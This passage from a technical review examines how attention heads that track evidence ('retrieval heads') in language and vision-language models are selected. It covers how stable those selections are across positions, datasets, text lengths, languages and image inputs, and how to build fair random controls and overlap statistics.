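The condition for activation is strict, since a head that ranked the ten documents at random would put the two gold documents first in only one prompt out of 45. A head that always attended most to the last two documents would be activated every time the gold documents came last but never when they came first, so it could be a sensitive head but not an expert head. Position does seem to affect many heads. More were activated when the gold documents were at the beginning or end than in the middle, though their attention to those documents was weaker. The nine orders appear to keep the two gold documents together, so they don't show whether the same heads would find two documents that are far apart.

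The researchers selected heads twice, once using attention from the question and once using attention from the model's answer. Across both selections, they list 18 expert heads in Llama, 12 in Mistral and 14 in Qwen. With layers numbered from zero, Llama's are in layers 8 to 17 of 32, and 11 of the 18 are in layers 13 and 14. Mistral's are in layers 15 to 19 of 32. Qwen's are in layers 14 to 24 of 28, with more than half in layers 19 and 22.

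The expert heads are therefore mostly in the middle layers of Llama and Mistral but in later layers of Qwen. Wu, Qu and colleagues interpret this as a difference in function, with middle layers integrating meaning in Llama and Mistral and deeper layers selecting evidence in Qwen. However, they picked the heads with the same test in all three models, so the heads' positions can't show that they do different things.

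To test document ranking, the researchers adjusted the thresholds until they had selected five heads per source of attention in each model. The table lists each head as (layer, head).

| Model | Attention from the question | Attention from the answer | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | (13,4), (14,13), (14,20), (14,22), (16,1) | (13,18), (14,13), (16,1), (16,8), (17,24) | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | (15,1), (15,27), (16,12), (16,22), (18,3) | (15,1), (15,27), (16,12), (18,3), (19,9) | 4 |
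| Qwen-2.5-7B | (16,0), (19,17), (19,20), (19,22), (21,5) | (19,15), (19,22), (21,5), (22,1), (22,7) | 2 |

Two random sets of five heads from 1,024 would usually share none, so all three overlaps are high. But in Llama and Qwen, three of the five heads change when the attention comes from the answer instead of the question. A head that passes the test at all nine positions can still be more prominent at one stage than at the other.

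The ranking test ordered the documents by a vote among the five heads. On HotpotQA's test questions, 90.7% of the documents that Llama's answer-based heads ranked in the top two were gold, compared with 66.3% when the researchers asked Llama to rank the documents in words and 75.2% for the best separate retrieval model. On MuSiQue, another benchmark of this type, the three figures were 83.6%, 69.6% and 70.3%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, they were 77.3%, 76.5% and 77.1%, so the heads had almost no advantage there by this measure.

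Stricter thresholds left fewer heads, but those heads ranked documents better. Wu, Qu and colleagues call this an ablation study, though they changed only which heads voted, without removing any from the model. They also found that expert heads activated more often when the model answered correctly. The study shows that some heads follow the evidence from position to position, but this correlation doesn't show that the model depends on them.

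### Which layers can take part

*Expert Heads* scored every head in every layer, so it could reveal a pattern across layers. Tran and colleagues did the same and found the highest-scoring CoRe heads in the middle layers of Mistral and Llama. When they removed the last half of the layers, the document ranking stayed nearly as good. Removing later layers can't change the attention of the heads that remain, because a head's attention depends only on the layers below it. With QRHeads and copying heads, the ranking held up only when they removed no more than 30–40% of the layers, which suggests that some of those heads are in later layers.

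Xue and colleagues chose the layers in advance. In two Qwen models, for example, they selected heads only from layers 3, 7, 15, 23 and 31. They later covered eight Qwen layers when recording examples of the models' reasoning, so the selection had left out at least three layers that could have contained suitable heads. Recording fewer layers saves memory, but readers can then infer little from the selected heads about where in the model evidence tracking happens.

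Some layers in hybrid models are ineligible. These models combine a few layers of ordinary attention, called full attention, with more layers that need less computation. A linear-attention layer condenses the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, so it has no separate softmax weight for each token and no attention mass to add up. A sliding-window layer has weights only for recent tokens, so its heads can't attend to a needle further back.

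*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) therefore searches only full-attention layers. In each model, it keeps only the two heads with the most attention mass on the needle, because lower-ranked heads gave noisier signals. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) chooses from even fewer candidates. Its models have six attention layers with eight heads each, but every four heads share one set of keys and values. The paper ranks these groups instead of single heads, which leaves 12 candidates and means its ranking can't be compared directly with a ranking of single heads.

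Leaving out the other layers is reasonable if retrieval depends on full attention, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention layers in three hybrid models, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. With only 15% of the attention heads active, retrieval was still nearly perfect. But *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) shows that the linear layers also contribute, by constructing the query that a full-attention head uses to search the text. A list of retrieval heads in a hybrid model therefore includes the parts that read the evidence but omits others that help find it.

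### Choosing heads for each question

The methods above select one set of heads and use it for every question. Tian, Mo and colleagues argue in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) that the most useful heads vary with the question. With Llama-3.2-1B, CoRe heads gave the best document rankings on programming and psychology questions, while QRHeads did best on scientific claims. Neither set consistently beat simply using every head in layers 7 to 12.

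An alternative, RouteHead, first tests each head alone as a re-ranker and keeps the best 64. For each training question, a search then repeatedly adds whichever of these heads most improves the ranking, until it has eight heads or no other head helps. Finally, the search tries replacing the chosen heads one at a time. A small network, the router, learns to predict the resulting set from the question, with a penalty for choosing too many heads. The router can then pick heads for a new question without labels showing which documents are relevant.

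RouteHead had the highest average scores of the attention-based methods in all four models. On BEIR, it beat QRHeads by 0.5 to 1.0 points of nDCG@10. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions require more reasoning, it beat CoRe heads by 0.3 to 0.6 points. It often did slightly worse than CoRe heads on code and mathematics. Tian and colleagues suggest this is because the router learned from ordinary web searches.

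These gains are small, and they don't show that different questions need different heads. They could also come from RouteHead's additional training data or from its pool of heads, which was chosen directly for ranking quality. A fixed set of eight heads, chosen from the same pool with the same training questions, would separate these effects, but the main comparisons don't include one. The sets for individual training questions may also be partly arbitrary, because if a question has one relevant document, many combinations of heads could rank it first, and the search stops at one of them.

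Because the router selects heads separately for each question, there is no single list of heads to compare with another. To measure stability, researchers could instead count how often the router selects each head and check whether the same heads are selected often on a new set of questions.

### Separate data for selection and testing

The highest scores in a large group are high partly because of luck. Suppose all 1,024 heads in a model had the same true score of 0.05, and each measurement had a standard error of 0.01. The top 16 would average about 0.075 on the examples used to select them, but 0.05 on new examples. Someone who tested them only on the selection examples would think the model had 16 specialised heads.

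Most of these researchers therefore tested the heads on other data. Xue and colleagues split their conversations in half, selected heads on one half and measured them on the other, then swapped the halves. Wu and colleagues built another set of needle tests for their removal experiments. Zhang and colleagues excluded their 70 selection questions from the evaluation and tested the heads on a different task, checking claims about books. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) goes further by selecting candidate heads on one split and then checking whether the effect of removing them recurs on another.

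New prompts aren't necessarily independent of the ones used to select heads. Wu and colleagues selected heads using tests built from three needles. A random split of those tests would almost certainly put all three needles in both halves, so a head that responded only to the word "sandwich" could do well on both. Splitting by needle would avoid this. In the repeated games of Xue and colleagues, each conversation contains ten games, so all ten have to go into the same half.

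The same caution applies to the settings of a selection rule. Tran and colleagues tuned the CoRe temperature on a separate part of the Natural Questions training data. Wu, Qu and colleagues compared thresholds on the HotpotQA test questions, so their finding that stricter thresholds work better still needs testing on new data.

### Random controls from the same layers

Researchers usually test whether selected heads matter by removing them and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. This comparison can be misleading if the selected heads are concentrated in certain layers. All of Llama's expert heads are in ten of its 32 layers, but only about 31% of control heads drawn at random from the whole model would be in those layers. If removing any heads from those ten layers harms the model more than removing heads elsewhere, the selected heads will seem special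 because of the layers they are in.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) describes how to avoid this. It studies heads that focus on a few earlier sentences in a model's reasoning. These heads are more common in late layers. For each layer where the researchers removed *k* of them, the control removed *k* random heads from the rest of that layer. When they removed 512 heads in total, some layers didn't have enough other heads left. In a layer where they had selected 60% of the heads, the control used the 60% with the lowest scores, so a fifth of the layer's heads were in both sets.

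*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses layer-matched controls to define the effect of a head set *S*:

$$E(S) = \bar{r} - t$$

Here *t* is the model's task score without the selected heads, and *r̄* is its average score over the random removals. If accuracy falls from 90% to 40% without the selected heads and to 85% without the random ones, the effect is 45 percentage points (85 − 40), not 50.

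That study averages over three random draws, which may be too few if the draws differ a lot. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranks the selected set among the random ones to get a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the selected heads were no different from random ones. With *R* random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*R* + 1), or 0.25 for three draws, 0.048 for 20 and 0.004 for 250. This paper began with 20 draws of 100 heads each. The random sets varied widely, so the researchers repeated two comparisons with 250 draws.

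They also tried a stricter control, matching heads by both layer and how much attention they usually give to images. This addresses the possibility that a selected head matters because it reads images in general, rather than because it finds the relevant one. One selected set beat all 20 of these control sets but not all 20 sets matched by layer alone, so the choice of control can change the conclusion. In a needle test, the equivalent would be to match heads by how much attention they give the long text when the question is unrelated to the needle.

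Controls can differ even within one paper. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares removing retrieval heads with removing an equal number of random heads, but takes the controls for its patching experiment from the same layers.

### Measuring agreement between two sets

The simplest measure of agreement between two sets of heads, *A* and *B*, is their overlap, the number of heads in both. Its meaning depends on the size of the sets and of the model. If someone drew both sets at random from *n* heads, the expected overlap would be

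$$\frac{|A| \times |B|}{n}$$

The Jaccard index divides the overlap by the number of heads that are in at least one of the sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

For example, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between copying heads and QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B for the top 32 heads and again for the top 64. The model has 1,024 heads.

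| Heads in each set | Shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard index | Jaccard index at chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The two sets of 32 share 8 heads, so their union has 32 + 32 − 8 = 56 heads, and 8/56 is 0.14. The two sets of 64 share 32 heads, so their union has 96, and 32/96 is 0.33. Zhang and colleagues take the small overlap in the top 32 as evidence that the two kinds of head have distinct roles. But the overlap is still far above chance, since fewer than one in 100,000 random pairs of sets would share eight or more heads.

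As the lists get longer, the shared part grows from a quarter of each list to half and the Jaccard index more than doubles, while the overlap is eight times the chance level in both rows. Some increase is inevitable because longer lists cover more of the model, but chance would add much less than this. This suggests that the scores agree better on which heads belong near the top than on which come first.

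Some of the agreement could also arise because both scores tend to be highest in the same layers. If the selected heads all came from the same ten layers, which contain 320 heads, two random sets of 32 from those layers would share 3.2 heads on average, rather than one, and two sets of 64 would share 12.8. The observed overlaps of 8 and 32 would still be higher, but only about 2.5 times as high. Estimates of chance overlap should therefore account for layers, for the same reason that random controls should.

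The Jaccard index is harder to interpret when the sets differ in size, which often happens when a threshold selects the heads. If one measurement keeps 31 heads and another keeps the same 31 plus 30 more, the index is only 0.51. It helps to report both set sizes along with the overlap.

Rank correlation avoids the cut-off by comparing the order of all heads. The usual measure, Spearman's ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It can hide large changes at the top. If you reverse the order of the first 64 heads in a ranking of 1,024, the new top 32 has no heads in common with the original top 32, yet ρ is 0.9995 because the other 960 heads haven't moved.

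Wu and colleagues compare models using Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so a few heads with very high scores can affect it strongly. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* reports ρ over all heads, along with the overlap between the top sets and the overlap expected by chance. A change in which heads score highest would therefore show up in the overlap even if ρ barely changed.

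## Repeated measurements within one model

Researchers can test whether retrieval heads are stable by keeping the model fixed, changing the test material and selecting the heads again. The *Expert Heads* study did this by varying the position of the evidence. Other studies have varied the questions, the dataset, the length of the text, the language or the form of the evidence. Some of these studies compare the resulting lists of heads. Others check that heads selected on one test still work on another, which doesn't show that a new selection would return the same heads.

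### New questions from the same dataset

Zhang and colleagues drew three separate samples of 128 questions each from Natural Questions and ranked the heads on each sample by QRscore, the attention mass from the question to the relevant documents. They compared the top 64 heads from each sample and used each set of heads to re-rank documents from BEIR.

| Model | Heads shared by each pair of lists | Expected by chance | nDCG@10 with each selection |
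|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51, 51, 53 | 4 | 49.8, 49.7, 49.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50, 53, 57 | 5 | 44.2, 44.4, 44.5 |

Each pair of lists shares 78% to 89% of its heads. The pairwise overlaps imply that at least 40 of Llama's heads and 46 of Qwen's are on all three lists. Between 7 and 14 heads change from one sample to the next, even though the task and the source of the questions stay the same. So if lists from two different datasets shared 50 of 64 heads, sampling alone could explain the difference.

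The re-ranking scores differ by at most 0.3 points. But the re-ranker uses only 16 heads, while the table gives overlaps for the top 64, so the sets of 16 may overlap more or less than the sets of 64 do.

### Other datasets

Tran and colleagues select CoRe heads by comparing attention to the relevant document with attention to distractors. They repeated the selection using MS MARCO, another collection of search questions, in place of Natural Questions. In both Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, seven of the top eight heads stayed the same. In Llama, head 1 of layer 16 replaced head 13 of layer 13, and in Mistral, head 9 of layer 19 replaced head 7 of layer 12. The average BEIR score changed by no more than 0.1 points.

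Changing the formula made a much bigger difference. On the same Natural Questions data, the top eight heads by QRscore and the top eight by CoRe shared only three heads in Llama and two in Mistral. However, MS MARCO is an easy test of transfer because, like Natural Questions, it pairs English search questions with short passages. A list selected on chat histories or planted needles might differ more.

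Two lists that share seven of eight heads can still perform differently. When Tran and colleagues lowered CoRe's temperature from 0.1 to 0.01, one head in Llama's list changed, with (13,3) replacing (8,11). That change lowered Llama's Quora score by nearly eight points but its average BEIR score by only half a point. With the MS MARCO list, which keeps (8,11), the Quora score barely fell. Head (8,11) therefore seems to matter a lot for finding near-duplicates and little for most other searches.

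Tran and colleagues report that four Mistral heads are common to all three temperatures, but their published lists share only three: (15,1), (16,12) and (18,0).

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between more varied datasets, but compared how well the selected heads performed instead of which heads were selected. They used QRscore to select one set of 16 heads on each of three datasets: Natural Questions, LongMemEval's chat histories and synthetic needles. They then used each set to rank BEIR documents and find the relevant messages in LongMemEval.

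| Heads selected on | Llama: BEIR nDCG@10 | Llama: LongMemEval recall | Qwen: BEIR nDCG@10 | Qwen: LongMemEval recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |
| Synthetic needles | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| Random choice | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |

All three sets do much better than random heads on both tests. Heads selected on LongMemEval have a small advantage on LongMemEval, of 1.7 points over the Natural Questions heads in Llama and 3.0 in Qwen. On BEIR, the three sets score within 1.2 points of each other.

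The sets could have these similar scores and still contain different heads. The re-ranker averages the attention of 16 heads. If a model had 40 heads that tracked relevant passages about equally well, many different groups of 16 would rank documents almost equally well, including groups with no heads in common.

CoRe heads from Natural Questions also transferred to other kinds of search. Tran and colleagues tested them on long documents in six languages. In Mistral, the CoRe heads scored 42.1 on average, compared with 36.0 for all heads together. In Llama, the scores were 43.5 and 40.2. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several documents, the CoRe heads found more of the relevant documents than all heads together in each of four models.

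The benefit of selecting heads depends on the model. Averaged over BEIR, CoRe heads beat all heads by 5.0 points in Phi-4 but by only 0.1 in Granite-3.2 8B. On Quora, Granite's CoRe heads scored 74.5, compared with 79.5 for all its heads together. Most of Granite's heads add little noise to the ranking, so selecting a subset helps less.

### Longer texts

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether heads selected on shorter texts work on longer ones. They varied length by changing the number of documents in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, they selected heads at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which originally had a limit of 32,000 tokens, the longer texts had 64,000 tokens. The search test in the table combines Natural Questions with FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

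| Model and test | Length of test | All heads | Heads from 32,000 tokens | Heads from longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, search | 32,000 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| Llama, search | 128,000 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama, LongMemEval | 128,000 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen, search | 32,000 | 40.0 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen, search | 64,000 | 17.4 | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen, LongMemEval | 64,000 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 77.0 |

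Heads selected on shorter texts always beat the full set of heads on longer texts. In the search tests, they scored 3 to 4 points lower than heads selected on longer texts, so the two selections must differ. On LongMemEval, the length of the texts used for selection made almost no difference. For Qwen, heads selected on longer texts did better even on short searches, which suggests that longer texts sometimes give a better selection overall rather than only one suited to long texts.

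Li and colleagues measured how much the list of selected heads changes with input length. They selected the top 5% of heads in six vision-language models on four needle tasks, at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table shows the share of heads selected at 8,000 tokens that were also selected at 128,000, averaged over the models. Two random selections of this size would share about 5% of their heads.

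| Needle | Heads shared |
|---|---|
| Text drawn as an image | 76% |
| Text | 71% |
| Complete image | 70% |
| Small picture inside a larger one | 60% |

Sampling noise probably accounts for part of the change, since each selection used only 20 different examples. In Zhang and colleagues' resampling test, lists from the same length and dataset shared 78% to 89% of their heads. That test used other models and list sizes, but the comparison suggests that length also affects which heads are selected, especially for image needles.

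Heads selected at only one length also come from different layers. For image needles in Qwen3-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, the average layer was 33 for heads selected only at 8,000 tokens and 52 for heads selected only at 128,000. Li and colleagues suggest that retrieval over longer texts may need representations that have passed through more layers.

They then tested whether heads selected at one text length also mattered at another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they switched off the 58 heads selected at 8,000 tokens and tested the model on texts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to 9.1% for text needles and zero for image needles. When they switched off the heads selected at 128,000 tokens and tested the model on texts of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens, accuracy was zero for both kinds of needle.

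The heads common to both lists could explain this result, because removing either list removes all of them. If the averages in the table hold for this model, the lists share about 41 of the 58 text heads and 35 of the 58 image heads. To find out whether the remaining heads matter only at their own length, researchers would have to switch off those heads alone.

### Different needles

The studies above average over many questions, so they don't show whether a head responds to every piece of evidence or only to some. Activation frequency is more informative. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K (13 according to the paper's introduction) and 36 in Yi-6B-200K had an activation frequency of 1, meaning they were active every time.

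Wu and colleagues' threshold implies that each model has 31 to 61 retrieval heads. If so, the heads that are always active are between a fifth and two fifths of Llama's retrieval heads, and more than half of Yi's. The top 50 heads in Llama will include a small group that is always active and a larger group whose activity depends on the needle.

An "always active" head can still miss many of the needle's tokens, because copying one token is enough to count as active in a test. Suppose a needle has 15 tokens and a head copies each one with a probability of one half, independently of the others. It would miss all 15 in only about one test in 33,000, so it would very probably have an activation frequency of 1 over 600 tests, even though it copied only about half of the tokens.

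### From one token to the next

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the active heads separately for each token of the answer. They used Wu and colleagues' definition, under which a head is active if it copies the token that the model writes. They compared the active heads at each step with those at the next step, and with a fixed list of the 20 heads active most often across many samples.

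| Model | Jaccard index with fixed list | Jaccard index between consecutive steps | Effective number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.46 | 0.37 | 61 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.21 | 0.50 | 134 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.18 | 0.51 | 35 |

The last column converts the entropy that Lin and colleagues report into an effective number of heads. An effective number of 45 means that the activity is as widely spread as if 45 heads were active equally often.

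The active heads clearly change during an answer, but comparing them with the fixed list exaggerates the disagreement. If seven heads were active at one step and all seven were on the list of 20, the index would still be only 7/20, or 0.35, which is Llama-3.1-8B's average. The effective number is better evidence that heads outside the list take part. It is well above 20 in four of the models, but about 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, so the fixed list could cover most of the activity there.

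The yes-or-no score also adds some variation. A head that puts 0.21 of its attention on the right token and 0.20 on the first token of the prompt is active, but it becomes inactive if the two weights swap. The score varies most for heads that are active about half of the time, and those heads also have high averages. For the sandwich sentence, Lin and colleagues plot the ten heads that varied most. Five of them have the same layer and head numbers as heads in Tran and colleagues' list of the top eight copying heads in Llama-3.1 8B. A head can therefore rank high on a fixed list and still switch on and off within one sentence.

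Lin and colleagues also tested whether the active heads matter more than the heads on the fixed list. At each step, they ran the model once to see which heads were active, discarded the resulting token, then generated it again with those heads switched off. For comparison, they switched off the same number of heads on average, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. The needle was a random identifier, so no model could have memorised it. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the active heads reduced accuracy to almost zero at nearly every length and depth, while switching off heads from the fixed list caused failures only in some cases.

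The researchers conclude that the active heads are irreplaceable at each step. However, the comparison favours the active heads over those on the fixed list, because the researchers chose them for having just found the token the model was about to write. The accuracy measure also magnifies small differences, since one wrong character in the identifier counts as a complete failure. If each of 20 tokens had a 90% chance of being right, the whole identifier would be right only 12% of the time.

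In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues switched off active heads in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model partly compensates. When they switched off five or more, an average of between 4.5 and 7 heads on the fixed list became active in their place. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were off.

The changes from step to step aren't random. A small network could predict which heads were active from the model's final hidden state, the vector it uses to compute the next token. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.80 and 0.86 in the five models.

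The researchers found similar variation on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts instead of copying a sentence. On this task, they scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the supporting facts, excluding the attention sink and the most recent tokens. They then used the five heads with the highest predicted scores to choose which parts of the text the model could see, and compared the answers with those from five fixed heads.

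| Model | Exact answers, heads chosen at each step | Exact answers, fixed heads | Exact answers, fixed random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6% | 39.8% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4% | 42.8% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 27.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.4% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.2% | 18.6% | 8.6% |

Choosing heads at each step helped substantially only in Llama-3.1-8B. In three models the gain was under two points, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better by 4.4 points. A fixed list poorly describes what happens at a given token, but for this task it often works about as well as choosing heads at each step.

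### Other languages

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the copying test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. They translated the same three needles and questions into each language, hid the needles in Wikipedia text in that language, and ran about 600 tests per language.

| Model | All heads | Retrieval heads in at least one language | In all five | In only one |
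|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 203 | 117 (57.6%) | 27 (13.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 183 | 84 (45.9%) | 22 (12.0%) |
| Phi-3.5-3B | 1,024 | 212 | 88 (41.5%) | 55 (25.9%) |

The percentages are shares of all the heads found in any language, so they are lower than the share of one language's heads that appear in every language. In Qwen, each language has about 160 retrieval heads on average, and 117 of them, or 73%, appear in all five languages. In Llama and Phi, the figure is 63%. If the lists were random, fewer than one head would appear in all five on average.

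Patel and colleagues counted a head as a retrieval head if its average copying score was at least 0.01. They attribute this threshold to Wu and colleagues, but Wu and colleagues used 0.1. With a 20-token needle, a head would qualify by copying one token in every fifth test. The lower threshold explains why 18% to 26% of heads qualify, compared with 3% to 6% in Wu and colleagues' models. Some of the heads found in only one language may be weak heads that happened to cross the threshold in that language.

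When Patel and colleagues tested Qwen on seven languages, the proportion of heads common to all seven fell. Some decline is unavoidable, because each new language can only remove heads from the shared group and add heads to the total.

Changing the task had a larger effect than changing the language. In a second test, the model had to answer in a different language from the needle, so it couldn't copy the words. The needle was in English, except when the answer had to be in English, in which case the needle was in Chinese. A separate language model matched each word of the answer to words in the needle. Patel and colleagues call the heads that attended to these needle words retrieval-transition heads. The matching was imperfect, with a precision of 0.67 for Chinese against a human annotator's judgements, but a different matching model gave nearly the same heads. For Chinese, 23 of the top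 25 stayed the same.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary retrieval heads and the transition heads for the same language shared 0 to 6 of their top 15, 8 to 10 of their top 25, and 25 to 30 of their top 50. Most of these overlaps are well above chance, which would give about one shared head in the top 25 and three in the top 50. But the strongest heads differ, with the leading transition heads mostly in layers 14 to 23 and many of the leading retrieval heads in the last few layers. For each kind of head, the rankings were similar across languages, with correlations mostly between 0.61 and 0.95.

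To see which heads mattered more, Patel and colleagues switched them off and tested the models on reasoning (MMLU-ProX and MGSM) and on finding answers in a passage (MLQA and XQuAD). In these tests, the text and the answer were in the same language. The table shows the change in score, in points, averaged over languages.

| Model and benchmark | 15 random | 15 retrieval | 15 transition | 25 random | 25 retrieval | 25 transition |
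|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-ProX | −3.3 | −3.2 | −11.5 | −0.5 | −7.8 | −18.7 |
| Qwen, MGSM | −5.5 | −3.3 | −12.4 | −1.4 | −5.0 | −17.0 |
| Qwen, MLQA | −1.2 | −1.1 | −4.9 | +1.1 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| Qwen, XQuAD | −1.8 | −1.2 | −3.7 | −0.2 | −2.7 | −4.3 |
| Llama, MMLU-ProX | −1.9 | −5.6 | −20.4 | −3.8 | −17.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, MGSM | −6.5 | −2.0 | −37.9 | −8.7 | −21.8 | −54.0 |
| Llama, MLQA | +1.5 | −1.0 | −4.9 | +1.0 | −4.8 | −10.0 |
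| Llama, XQuAD | +1.8 | −2.5 | −2.3 | +1.6 | −5.3 | −7.0 |

Removing 25 retrieval heads always did more damage than removing 25 random heads. Removing 15 did no more damage than removing 15 random heads on any of the four benchmarks in Qwen, or on MGSM in Llama. The random results are erratic, though. Removing 15 random heads lowered Qwen's MGSM score by 5.5 points, but removing 25 lowered it by only 1.4. Several random draws for each number of heads would show whether the 15 retrieval heads really matter no more than random ones or the random set was unusually harmful.

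Removing transition heads hurt performance more than removing retrieval heads in every comparison except the one that removed 15 heads from Llama on XQuAD, but not all of this damage was to retrieval. Patel and colleagues examined MMLU-ProX questions that Qwen answered correctly with all its heads but got wrong after one or the other set was removed. In German, 64% of the errors after removing transition heads were incoherent text, such as endless repetition, compared with 13% after removing retrieval heads. Qwen may therefore need its transition heads to write coherent German, even when it has no evidence to find.

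### Images and rendered pages

In their four needle tasks, Li and colleagues found that text and image needles share some retrieval heads, but each also has its own. Text drawn as an image mostly activated the same heads as ordinary text. The content of the evidence seems to matter more for these heads than its format.

The heads also mattered outside the needle tasks. Li and colleagues combined the heads from all four tasks and switched them off in Qwen3-VL-8B while it answered questions about long documents. Its score fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on MMLongBench-Doc and from 71.2% to 8.9% on SlideVQA. Switching off random heads instead reduced the scores to 32.2% and 52.6%. These losses are still large, so removing this many heads does some general harm whichever heads they are.

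On four image-reasoning benchmarks, removing the selected heads lowered scores by an average of 24 points when the model answered directly and 39 points when it wrote out its reasoning first. Written reasoning may require the model to attend to the evidence more often. It also gives a model without those heads more text in which to make mistakes.

Pei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, compared rankings of heads across datasets when the whole text is an image. They drew long documents as pictures of pages and recorded where the evidence was on each page. A vision-language model divides such a picture into small patches. For a head *h*, the score is

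$$\bar{R}_h = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_p w_p\,a^h_p$$

where *a* is the attention weight on patch *p*, *w* is the proportion of that patch covered by evidence, and *ρ* is the proportion of the whole image covered by evidence. A head that spread all its attention evenly over the image would score 1, whatever the size of the evidence. Models that answer without written reasoning get their score from the first token of the answer. For reasoning models, Pei and colleagues use the first token about which the model is very uncertain, on the view that this is when it looks for evidence.

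The rankings of all heads had a Spearman correlation above 0.44 for every pair of datasets. A correlation of 0.44 still allows many heads to rank differently from one dataset to another, although Pei and colleagues call it remarkably high. The top of the ranking may be more stable than the full ranking, because two heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, (24,29) and (21,11), scored high on every dataset. Fewer than 1.65% of the model's heads passed the threshold, which was halfway between the lowest and highest scores. One head with an extremely high score would raise this threshold and could exclude heads that would otherwise pass.

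Switching off the five most frequently active heads gave these F1 scores. The OCR heads are those that other researchers had linked to reading text in images.

| Dataset | No heads removed | Random heads | OCR heads | Evidence heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocMath | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Qasper | 28.4 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| HotpotQA | 28.5 | 26.6 | 28.3 | 23.8 |
| MuSiQue | 9.3 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 7.8 |

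The average loss was 4.10 points for the evidence heads, 0.66 for random heads and 0.45 for OCR heads. (The paper's prose swaps the last two figures.) More than half of the evidence heads' loss comes from Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers. The model scored so low on DocMath to begin with that removing heads could hardly reveal anything. So although the ranking is similar across datasets, the evidence that the same five heads matter comes mainly from two datasets.

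### A guarantee near one input

Repeated tests can only sample the inputs that a model might receive. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that a head's behaviour holds at every point in a small region around one input. The model converts the input's tokens into vectors called embeddings, and the region includes every set of vectors that can be reached by changing each entry by up to a small amount *ε*.

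The method calculates a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for the attention weight on each token anywhere in the region. The attention weights must add up to one, so the mass on the evidence tokens *E* is always at least

$$\max\Big(\sum_{j \in E} l_j,\; 1 - \sum_{j \notin E} u_j\Big)$$

Suppose the weight on a single evidence token is between 0.50 and 0.70, and the weights on the only two other tokens are at most 0.25 and 0.15. The weights sum to 1 and the other two total at most 0.40, so the evidence token's weight is at least 0.60. If this guaranteed minimum is at least as high as a chosen threshold, such as 0.2, the head has a certificate for that input.

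The certified region is too small to cover even a single changed word, let alone a new question, a different needle or a longer text. In the experiments, values of *ε* between 0.001 and 0.002 were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest input with one token replaced. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also built regions around five paraphrases of a sentence for BERT-tiny, a very small model, which brings the method closer to real variation in wording.

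The "evidence" in these experiments was either the token that a head attended to most or a fixed position, not a planted fact. The certificate would be equally valid if the token had nothing to do with the answer, and it doesn't show what the model does with the information.

Certificates can nonetheless separate heads that look alike in ordinary tests. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that attend to a previous occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked 60 sentences for a related property, that the same token keeps the largest weight throughout the region. With *ε* at 0.0005, one head passed for all 60 sentences and the other for only one. A head that fails may still be stable, because the calculated limits are wider than the range the weights actually take.

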